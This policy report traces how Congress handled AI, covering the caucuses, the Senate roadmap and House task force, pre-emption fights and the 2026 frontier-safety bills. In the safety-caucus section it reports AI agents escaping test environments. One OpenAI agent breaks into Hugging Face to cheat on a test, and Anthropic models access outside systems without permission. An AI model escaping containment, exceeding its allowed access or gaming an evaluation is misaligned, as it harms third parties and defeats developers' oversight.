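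Similarly, many of the House task force's 24 members already belonged to the House caucus, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who led the task force, according to DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force*. Party leaders needed people who knew something about AI, and caucus membership was probably a sign of that. A policy group that had briefed the caucus before 2024 would already have known some of the people who wrote the House report.

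Don Beyer, the caucus's vice-chair in 2024, now leads it with Obernolte, Michael McCaul and Doris Matsui. In March 2025 Beyer and Obernolte reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, the only bill the Senate roadmap had asked senators to pass outright, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). The caucus was properly registered in 2026 and its chairs were active on AI, though they did much of this work in their own names.

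### The Senate AI caucus

Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, founded the Senate AI Caucus in March 2019. Portman, who attended the ninth Insight Forum as a former senator, told it that they had thought the Senate needed its own AI expertise (*Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, Portman, 2023). Mike Rounds replaced Portman as co-chair. Three of the four hosts of the forums, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, belonged to the caucus.

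The Senate AI Caucus has a better legislative record than the House caucus. Its official web page, *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, credits it with 15 bills that became law. The table describes some of these, along with a training law that Portman mentioned in his statement.

| Law | What it did |
|---|---|
| AI Initiative Act | Coordinated and expanded federal AI research |
| National AI Research Resource Task Force Act | Set up an expert group to plan shared computing power for researchers |
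| AI in Government Act | Set rules for the government's own use of AI |
| Deepfake Report Act | Required regular official studies of the threat from deepfakes |
| AI for the Armed Forces Act | Wrote recommendations on military AI training into law |
| AI Training Act | Provided training for officials who buy AI systems |

None of these laws restricts companies that develop AI. Portman wrote that the early laws covered research funding and the government's own use of AI because members were still learning about the technology. Most also passed as parts of much larger bills. Nextgov's *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus* (2021) quoted a Senate aide who called this partly a "symptom of gridlock". The yearly defence bill was one of the few that reliably passed, and AI proposals could often be justified on national security grounds.

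It is hard to say how much credit the caucus deserves. Its members introduced the bills as individual senators, and the AI Initiative Act took months of work with the House Science Committee. The caucus had only eight members when eight of its bills became law in 2020. But the aide said that staff had spent "hundreds of hours" on the bills that year, and Portman alone had put forward 11 pieces of AI legislation. This suggests that a few determined senators and their aides can achieve a good deal, as long as their proposals are uncontroversial enough to fit into a must-pass bill.

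More than a dozen outside organisations, including Stanford University and Google, publicly supported the bill to plan a research resource. The idea for it came from the National Security Commission on AI, the official body that Eric Schmidt chaired. The commission also recommended the military training. *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills* describes another bill by the caucus's founders, which was based on the commission's final report. The roadmap's later $32 billion figure also came from the commission.

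Catastrophic risk was a minor subject for this caucus, though its founders asked the National Science Foundation to prioritize AI safety and ethics (*Heinrich, Portman Urge National Science Foundation to Prioritize Safety and Ethics*). In 2023 Portman was open to "structures to monitor and manage novel risks" from the most advanced systems, but he opposed a single regulator for AI and wanted anyone proposing new powers to show first that existing ones were not enough.

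There is less evidence that the Senate caucus is still active. Its page lists Mitt Romney and Mike Braun, who left the Senate in January 2025, alongside Jon Husted, who arrived that month. The laws it gives as examples all date from the winter of 2020–21. The Senate keeps no register that would show whether the caucus is active. Heinrich and Rounds may well still use it to brief colleagues. But two of its members, Ben Ray Luján and John Hickenlooper, called for a select committee on AI in autumn 2026, which suggests they want something stronger than a caucus.

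### The incidents behind the AI safety caucus

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer. Whitesides's office called it the first caucus in Congress to focus specifically on the safety and security risks of advanced AI (*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026).

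The founders cited recent incidents as their reason. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself, escaped from its testing environment. It then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test, though nobody had told it to. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got out of testing environments during evaluations of their cybersecurity skills and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

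The incidents changed an argument that had run through the earlier venues, because they are direct evidence that developers can fail to contain their own systems. In 2023, breaking into other computers was one of Stuart Russell's "red lines" for AI systems, and sceptics could still call the danger speculative. By 2026, AI systems had broken into other computers without instructions while their developers were testing them. The incidents were not catastrophes, and the OpenAI agent was only trying to get a better test result.

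The founders described the danger more plainly than the Senate hosts or the House task force had. In the announcement from Rep. George Whitesides's office, they warned of "catastrophic misuse", people losing control of advanced AI, and dangers to national security.

The caucus's one-page description also emphasizes cyberattacks, a more familiar threat. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, quoted its claim that AI tools have "drastically reduced the technical skills" needed to break into computers. The quoted passage lists critical infrastructure, personal data and the financial sector as likely targets. Cyberattacks are probably a better subject for recruiting members than loss of control, because every district has a hospital or a power company that someone could attack.

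### What the new caucus plans to do

The founders set out five tasks. The last column of the table suggests how a policy group might use each one.

| Task | The founders' plan | Opening for a policy group |
|---|---|---|
| Champion AI safety legislation | Develop proposals and endorse existing bipartisan bills | Offer draft text, or seek an endorsement for a bill it supports |
| Respond to incidents | Have developers, technical experts and officials brief members and staff | Send a specialist who can explain what went wrong |
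| Equip congressional offices | Provide information and connect offices with outside experts | Meet aides it does not already know |
| Elevate AI safety publicly | Issue statements, write op-eds and hold press events | Supply evidence that members can cite |
| Shape Congress's agenda | Give members outside the committees of jurisdiction a way to contribute | Find sponsors beyond the usual committees |

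Briefings after incidents may be the most useful of these to a research institute. Members pay attention to subjects in the news, and an organisation that tests AI models can tell them what a developer may prefer to leave out. The caucus would compete with committees, though. The chairman of the House Science Committee issued a statement after a briefing on an AI agent's cyber incident on 15 September, two months before the caucus existed, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *Artificial Intelligence*. The caucus could add to the committees' work mainly by including members who do not sit on one of them.

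The plans favour some policy groups over others. The founders promised to engage "technical experts and industry leaders", but did not mention civil rights organisations, unions or consumer groups. Groups that study dangerous capabilities easily fit that description, while those that work on biased hiring would have to find another venue or persuade the caucus to define safety more broadly.

The launch announcement quotes only the three co-chairs, who did not credit any policy group with endorsing the caucus or helping to set it up. Groups may have helped privately, as they often do with legislation. Without a public list of supporters, outsiders cannot tell which groups have the founders' attention.

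### From Casar to Obernolte

The caucus started with 29 members, counting its three co-chairs. Eight are Republicans, including Moran, the only Republican co-chair, and 21 are Democrats. Three of the Republicans, Mike Kennedy, Celeste Maloy and Blake Moore, represent Utah.

Many members already work on AI elsewhere. Beyer, Matsui and Obernolte are three of the four chairs of the older House caucus. Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee co-chair the House Democrats' own commission on AI, and Zoe Lofgren is one of its two ex officio co-chairs, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). This overlap lets a policy group reach several bodies through the same few offices, but it also means the new caucus may reach fewer new people than its size suggests.

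Its members disagree sharply about how far to go in regulating AI. In September, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Whitesides complained at the launch that people in Washington too often framed the debate as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI. Casar's bill would not ban all AI, but it goes much further than the "smart, targeted solutions" Whitesides wants.

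Obernolte prefers lighter rules. In June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. It would also give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would write voluntary standards, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft also included outside audits, whose results would go to the centre, so Obernolte does not oppose all oversight. Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam co-sponsored the draft, and all four are founding members of the caucus.

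Pre-emption divides the caucus most clearly. Matsui argued in a November 2025 letter that people who wanted to block state laws for the sake of innovation had the trade-off "exactly backwards", because clear rules gave people the confidence to use new products (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui). When the draft, a major proposal from four caucus members, later came out, the groups most likely to want the caucus's help criticised its pre-emption of state laws. These included civil society organisations, unions and AI safety advocates.

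The members agree more on testing and incident reporting. In September, the AI working group of another bipartisan group, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), wrote to President Trump as he met China's president, Xi Jinping. It wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting. A week earlier, Trahan and Beyer had led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). A policy group with a narrow proposal for incident reporting probably has a better chance of an endorsement than one that wants licensing or a pause.

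Disagreement should do less damage in the caucus than it did in the Senate forums, because the caucus does not have to produce a joint text. If the caucus cannot agree to endorse a bill, a policy group can still ask individual caucus members to co-sponsor it.

### What founders and sceptics expect

Whitesides told Politico that he wanted the caucus to be "a conduit" through which members could refine legislation and bring it to the House floor (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). He thought most other groups in the House either concentrated on educating members or wrote legislation within one party. That reasonably describes the older caucus and the Democrats' commission, but the new caucus has no more right to floor time than they do.

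Smalley reported that the founders also cited midterm polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43 per cent trusted neither party to handle it. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek (*AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026) that safety requirements seemed to have support in both parties. She thought these might include independent testing and public reports on incidents.

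The president is a serious obstacle. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that consensus was hard to reach while Trump remained opposed to regulation. For that reason, Smalley considered the number of Republican founders, seven, notable. Their presence does not show that they would vote for a bill the White House opposed, especially since the founders promised only "targeted" measures.

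Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, doubts that it can regulate AI companies at all. He wrote that the companies' chief executives draft the laws that govern them and fund politicians through political action committees. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. He was replying to a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, not commenting on the caucus. But his objection also applies to caucus members, because the House rules that stop a caucus from accepting a company's money do not stop its members from accepting campaign contributions.

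Some senators want a body with more power. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. That committee could report bills to both chambers, which no caucus can do. If Congress creates a similar committee for AI, policy groups will have a stronger reason to take their draft bills there, although the caucus could still help them find co-sponsors.

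The AI safety caucus is weeks old, so it has no record to judge. It began at the end of a Congress, and its founders will have to register it again in 2027, when the House will have a Democratic majority.

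## What became law

The Senate roadmap and the House report, unlike the AI safety caucus, are old enough to judge by the laws that followed them. By December 2026 Congress had passed one stand-alone law on a subject both documents raised, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. It had also attached a few smaller measures to the yearly defence acts, but had not passed a law requiring developers to test powerful AI models before releasing them.

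### Eleven recommendations

A bill expires if it has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress, and its sponsors have to start again. Every pending AI bill expired this way in January 2025, and those still pending in January 2027 will too.

| Recommendation | Document | Bill or measure | Furthest stage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence | Roadmap | No single bill | Yearly spending bills | Not met; AI research received $3.32 billion in 2025 |
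| Give researchers shared computing power | Roadmap | CREATE AI Act | Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024 | Not law; House sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025 |
| Support the AI Safety Institute | Roadmap | Future of AI Innovation Act | Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024 | Not law; the institute exists under another name |
| Review gaps in financial regulation | Roadmap | S. 3050 | Introduced in October 2023 | Expired in January 2025 |
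| Act against intimate deepfakes | Both | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Signed on 19 May 2025 | Law |
| Pass a comprehensive privacy law | Roadmap | American Privacy Rights Act | Introduced in June 2024; a House committee cancelled its markup | Expired in January 2025 |
| Decide when to require testing before release | Roadmap | Several competing bills | Senate Commerce Committee approved one in July 2024 | Not law; Senate talks stalled in September 2026 |
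| Decide when export controls should cover powerful AI systems | Roadmap | ENFORCE Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in May 2024 | Expired in January 2025 |
| Assess how likely and how dangerous AGI is | Roadmap | Defence act for 2026 | Signed in December 2025 | Law, but only for the Pentagon |
| Oversee policy on autonomous weapons | House report | Defence act for 2025 | Signed in December 2024 | Law; yearly reports to Congress |
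| Study federal and state AI laws | House report | None | None | Members fought over overriding state laws instead |

Much of the progress in the table came at one meeting on 31 July 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CREATE AI Act, the Future of AI Innovation Act, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and an AI accountability bill from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Schumer told the Senate the next day that it was "making important progress" two months after the roadmap.

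However, three of those four bills were older than the roadmap. Heinrich, Young and Rounds, three of the four hosts, had introduced the CREATE AI Act with Democrat Cory Booker in July 2023, before the first forum. Thune and Klobuchar introduced their bill that November, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024. The roadmap may still have helped Cantwell justify devoting a markup to AI.

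### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms have to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024. The Senate passed it without opposition that December, but the House did not act before the Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it again in February, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April.

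The bill came a month after the roadmap, so the roadmap could have influenced it. But the hosts had only supported considering legislation on intimate images, and neither sponsor was a host. Cruz took up the issue after a classmate made fake nude pictures of a Texas teenager and her family struggled to get them removed. Melania Trump, the president's wife, campaigned for the bill in 2025. The bill would probably have passed without the roadmap or the House report.

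It was also easier to pass than most of the other bills. The victims were identifiable and the harm had already happened. Its duties fall on people who publish the images and platforms that host them, and it adds almost none for companies that develop AI models.

### What the defence acts carried

The defence authorisation act for 2024, which President Biden signed in December 2023, required the Pentagon to set up rewards for people who find flaws in AI models and to study how adversaries could attack military AI. The hosts had proposed both measures in S. 3050, along with the review of financial regulation. Much of the military part of their bill therefore became law five months before they published the roadmap. They recommended the financial part in the roadmap, but it never left committee, even though the majority leader was one of its sponsors.

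The defense authorization act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report each year on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The House task force wanted similar oversight, but it can't have caused this requirement. Negotiators had settled the text before the task force's report came out, and Biden signed the act six days after the report.

In the act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. Of the measures that passed, this is the closest to the roadmap's request that Congress define AGI and assess its risks. The act came 19 months after the roadmap, so the roadmap could have influenced it, but by then many people had urged Congress to prepare for AGI. The provision also covers military planning, not the companies trying to build AGI.

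The defence act for 2027 is the next opportunity. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) reported that AI was among the main subjects of both versions.

### Why the other recommendations failed

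The roadmap's proposal of $32 billion a year would have required Congress to increase spending on AI research about tenfold. News coverage understated the request. Jalonick (2024) reported that the hosts wanted $32 billion "over the next three years", but the roadmap says "per year". Even the lower figure would have been almost $11 billion a year, more than three times what AI research received in 2025. A 2023 law had also capped non-defence spending for the next two years. The hosts proposed emergency funding, which is exempt from such caps, but most members did not regard AI research as an emergency.

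**The 2024 election.** Schumer had hoped to pass some bills by the end of 2024, but the roadmap came out in May, which left little time. At the end of July, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass two of the Rules Committee's three bills on AI in elections by unanimous consent, which avoids a long debate but fails if a single senator objects. A Republican senator blocked the request. Bills on how candidates may use AI were especially hard to pass in the middle of a campaign.

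The campaign group Demand Progress (2025) complained to Schumer that good bills on the technology industry too often failed to pass, including under his leadership. Hickok and Rotenberg noted that Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the talks. Both explanations can be true, because he controlled floor time but needed Republican votes to end debate.

The privacy bill is a clearer case of leaders stopping legislation. Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, announced it in April 2024, so the heads of the main committees in both chambers supported it before the roadmap appeared. House Republican leaders opposed it, and McMorris Rodgers cancelled the markup in June. The four senators' sentence of support did not help because the opposition was in the House.

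**The White House.** President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's main order on AI. That June, his Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre still evaluates models, but no statute establishes it, so a future administration could close it. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a June 2026 House draft incorporated the latest version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would make the centre permanent.

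The roadmap's proposal on export controls came closest to being carried out without Congress. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

### The first fight over pre-emption

The House task force had recommended a study before Congress decided whether to override state AI laws. In May 2025, without waiting for one, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the task force, supported this moratorium. LawAI, a research institute that had attended a Senate forum under its earlier name, the Legal Priorities Project, said the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

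Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans, with 53 seats, could have lost three votes and still passed the moratorium without any Democrats. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz, who was leading the effort, but the deal collapsed. She then joined Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Edward Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium. By the evening of 30 June, at least four Republicans publicly opposed the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025).

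The Senate adopted the amendment the next day by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it, so all four hosts voted to remove the moratorium, but so did Cruz. The result exaggerates how many senators opposed pre-emption, because pre-emption's supporters had nothing to gain by voting for a proposal that had already lost. Demand Progress told Schumer that the vote fitted a pattern in which large technology companies tend to lose when senators have to vote in public. The four Republican defections are better evidence of that pattern than the final count.

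### From the defence bill to the FRONTIER Act

Republicans tried again that autumn to pre-empt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language. They considered attaching it to the defence act for 2026 but dropped the idea in December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so supporters of pre-emption still needed Congress.

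In March 2026 the White House gave Congress a framework for overriding state laws that placed "undue burdens" on AI and stopping states from regulating how companies develop it. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that states would keep general laws against fraud, laws to protect children and consumers, and control over where companies build data centres. The framework was narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but it still covered the state laws that safety groups cared about most, which applied to developers of the most advanced models.

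Obernolte had meanwhile begun working with Lori Trahan, who wanted more oversight of AI. Their June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would override state laws for three years and, in return, give the largest developers federal safety duties. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

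Few groups were satisfied with the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". DLA Piper warned that the draft's wording could override several state laws on developers, including three aimed at the most advanced models. LawAI called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it", and advised Congress not to pass it. But it said a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

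In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which moved in that direction. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent AI audits, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the sponsors had narrowed the pre-emption after "substantial engagement and feedback". She called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

Representative Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes how the rules would work:

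- Developers fall into tiers, and each tier has to meet the requirements of the tiers below it as well as its own.
- Independent organisations review the developers' safety work. A congressional watchdog reports every year on whether the reviewers are really independent of the AI industry.
- A developer that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general can help enforce the law if they opt in.
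- In an emergency, the secretary of commerce can suspend or restrict a developer's activities to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

Independent review and the power to stop a dangerous project are close to what several guests requested at the eighth Senate forum, but neither the roadmap nor the House report proposed them. Obernolte's change of position is therefore hard to attribute to his time on the task force, especially since he backed the moratorium after the task force had finished. He needed Democratic votes to pass any pre-emption through the Senate in an ordinary bill, and Trahan required federal regulation in return.

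### The push of September 2026

In September, two months after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products could threaten humanity's existence. Solender described the reaction in Congress as a panic, and members of both parties revived bills that had been waiting for a vote.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders about S. 2938, their bill for a testing programme in the Department of Energy. They argued that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally. He wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that the tests would continue.

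Trahan and Don Beyer led the House effort. On 16 September they and eight colleagues asked House leaders for an urgent response to what they called "warning shots", according to Trahan's office. They asked leaders to advance the dozens of bipartisan AI bills that committees had already reported, along with others ready for committee consideration, but did not insist on the FRONTIER Act. Three of the ten signatories were Republicans: Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. Six of the ten had served on the House task force, including its two leaders.

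At least four proposals were competing for attention by then.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main idea | Department with the new power | Stage in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley and Blumenthal | A federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Energy | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Public safety plans, independent reviews and incident reports; pre-emption | Commerce | Introduced |
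| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu and Moran | A way for people to shut down powerful models | Homeland Security | Introduced |
| Senate frontier AI bill | Thune and Klobuchar, with Cruz | Companies must guard against catastrophic risks under federal oversight | Commerce, with its powers in dispute | Not yet reintroduced |

The fourth column shows why committee jurisdiction was still a problem three years after the forums. The sponsors had chosen three different departments, and each choice would strengthen different committees. They also had policy reasons for their choices. Trahan wanted the work done in Commerce, "out in the open", rather than hidden inside the national security agencies. Supporters of Energy can cite its long experience with nuclear weapons and its secure laboratories.

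### What the leaders answered

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave supporters of these bills little encouragement. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, according to Roll Call. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he also said Congress might need to do something. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reports that some Democrats asked him to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards. But Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before members left for six weeks of campaigning. Even Obernolte doubted that more weeks in session would produce a law.

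Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted to "slow down the pace of development" and cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing, but he did not control the House schedule.

Thune, Senate majority leader since 2025, was more open than Johnson. He said "Congress has a job to do" but wanted a "light touch". He was also a sponsor of one of the bills. His deputy, John Barrasso, told reporters he did not see a solution that would reach a vote.

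Trump called the fears a "hoax" and wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Thune thought the president was less firm in private. He told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that Trump was "not really dug in" and mostly disliked the noise around the subject. Thune may be right, but few Republicans would risk a vote for regulation because of his private conversation with the president.

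Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the Senate's Thune–Klobuchar bill the one most likely to lead to action that year but reported disputes over how far it should go. A draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Thune named two further disagreements. The bill let companies choose whether to have models tested before release, but Democrats wanted to make the tests compulsory. Cantwell also wanted the Department of Commerce to be able to write binding rules, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much power.

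In May 2024 the hosts left the question of compulsory testing to committees, which still had not settled it more than two years later. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, said that any markup would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress, adding, "I'm frustrated by that."

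The Democrats' victory in November changed who would make the next decisions. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, promised to move bipartisan bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, according to Giella. Senator Hickenlooper's office released a similar list that also included a possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. Either plan would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

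### Members and staff after the forums

Supporters of the forums and the task force can point to results other than laws, and most often claim that members and their staff learned about AI. Dozens of aides took notes at the forums, but nobody has published a measure of what they knew before and after. Staff also change jobs often, so some of those who learned about AI in 2023 have since left Congress.

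The learning did not reach everyone. Johnson helped create the House task force and received its report, yet he said on a podcast in 2026 that he had never used an AI chatbot. He told reporters in September, "Congress is not the expert on this subject."

The evidence about members who later sponsored bills is better. Obernolte leads the FRONTIER Act, Lieu leads the kill-switch bill, and Beyer has reintroduced the CREATE AI Act with Obernolte. All three served on the task force, but they already knew the subject and would probably have sponsored AI bills anyway. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, Lieu studied computer science, and Beyer belonged to the older AI caucus. The task force also did not bring together the pairs behind the two new bills, because Obernolte's and Lieu's partners, Trahan and Moran, were not members.

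The task force may have made these members more willing to act as a group. Six people who had spent most of 2024 negotiating a report signed the same letter in 2026, although they disagreed about pre-emption. Several of them had also worked together in the older caucus, so the task force can be only part of the reason.

The Senate forums have a weaker claim. None of the four hosts is a lead sponsor of the main safety bills from September 2026. Hawley, who pressed hard for a vote on testing, refused to attend the first forum. Days before it met, he and Blumenthal had published their own plan for regulating AI, after holding public hearings in a Judiciary subcommittee. Thune and Klobuchar also worked through a committee. The ordinary committee process, which Schumer had considered too slow, therefore produced at least two of the Senate's most serious proposals on catastrophic risk, but neither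 has become law.

Solender reported that Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, which they have now done.
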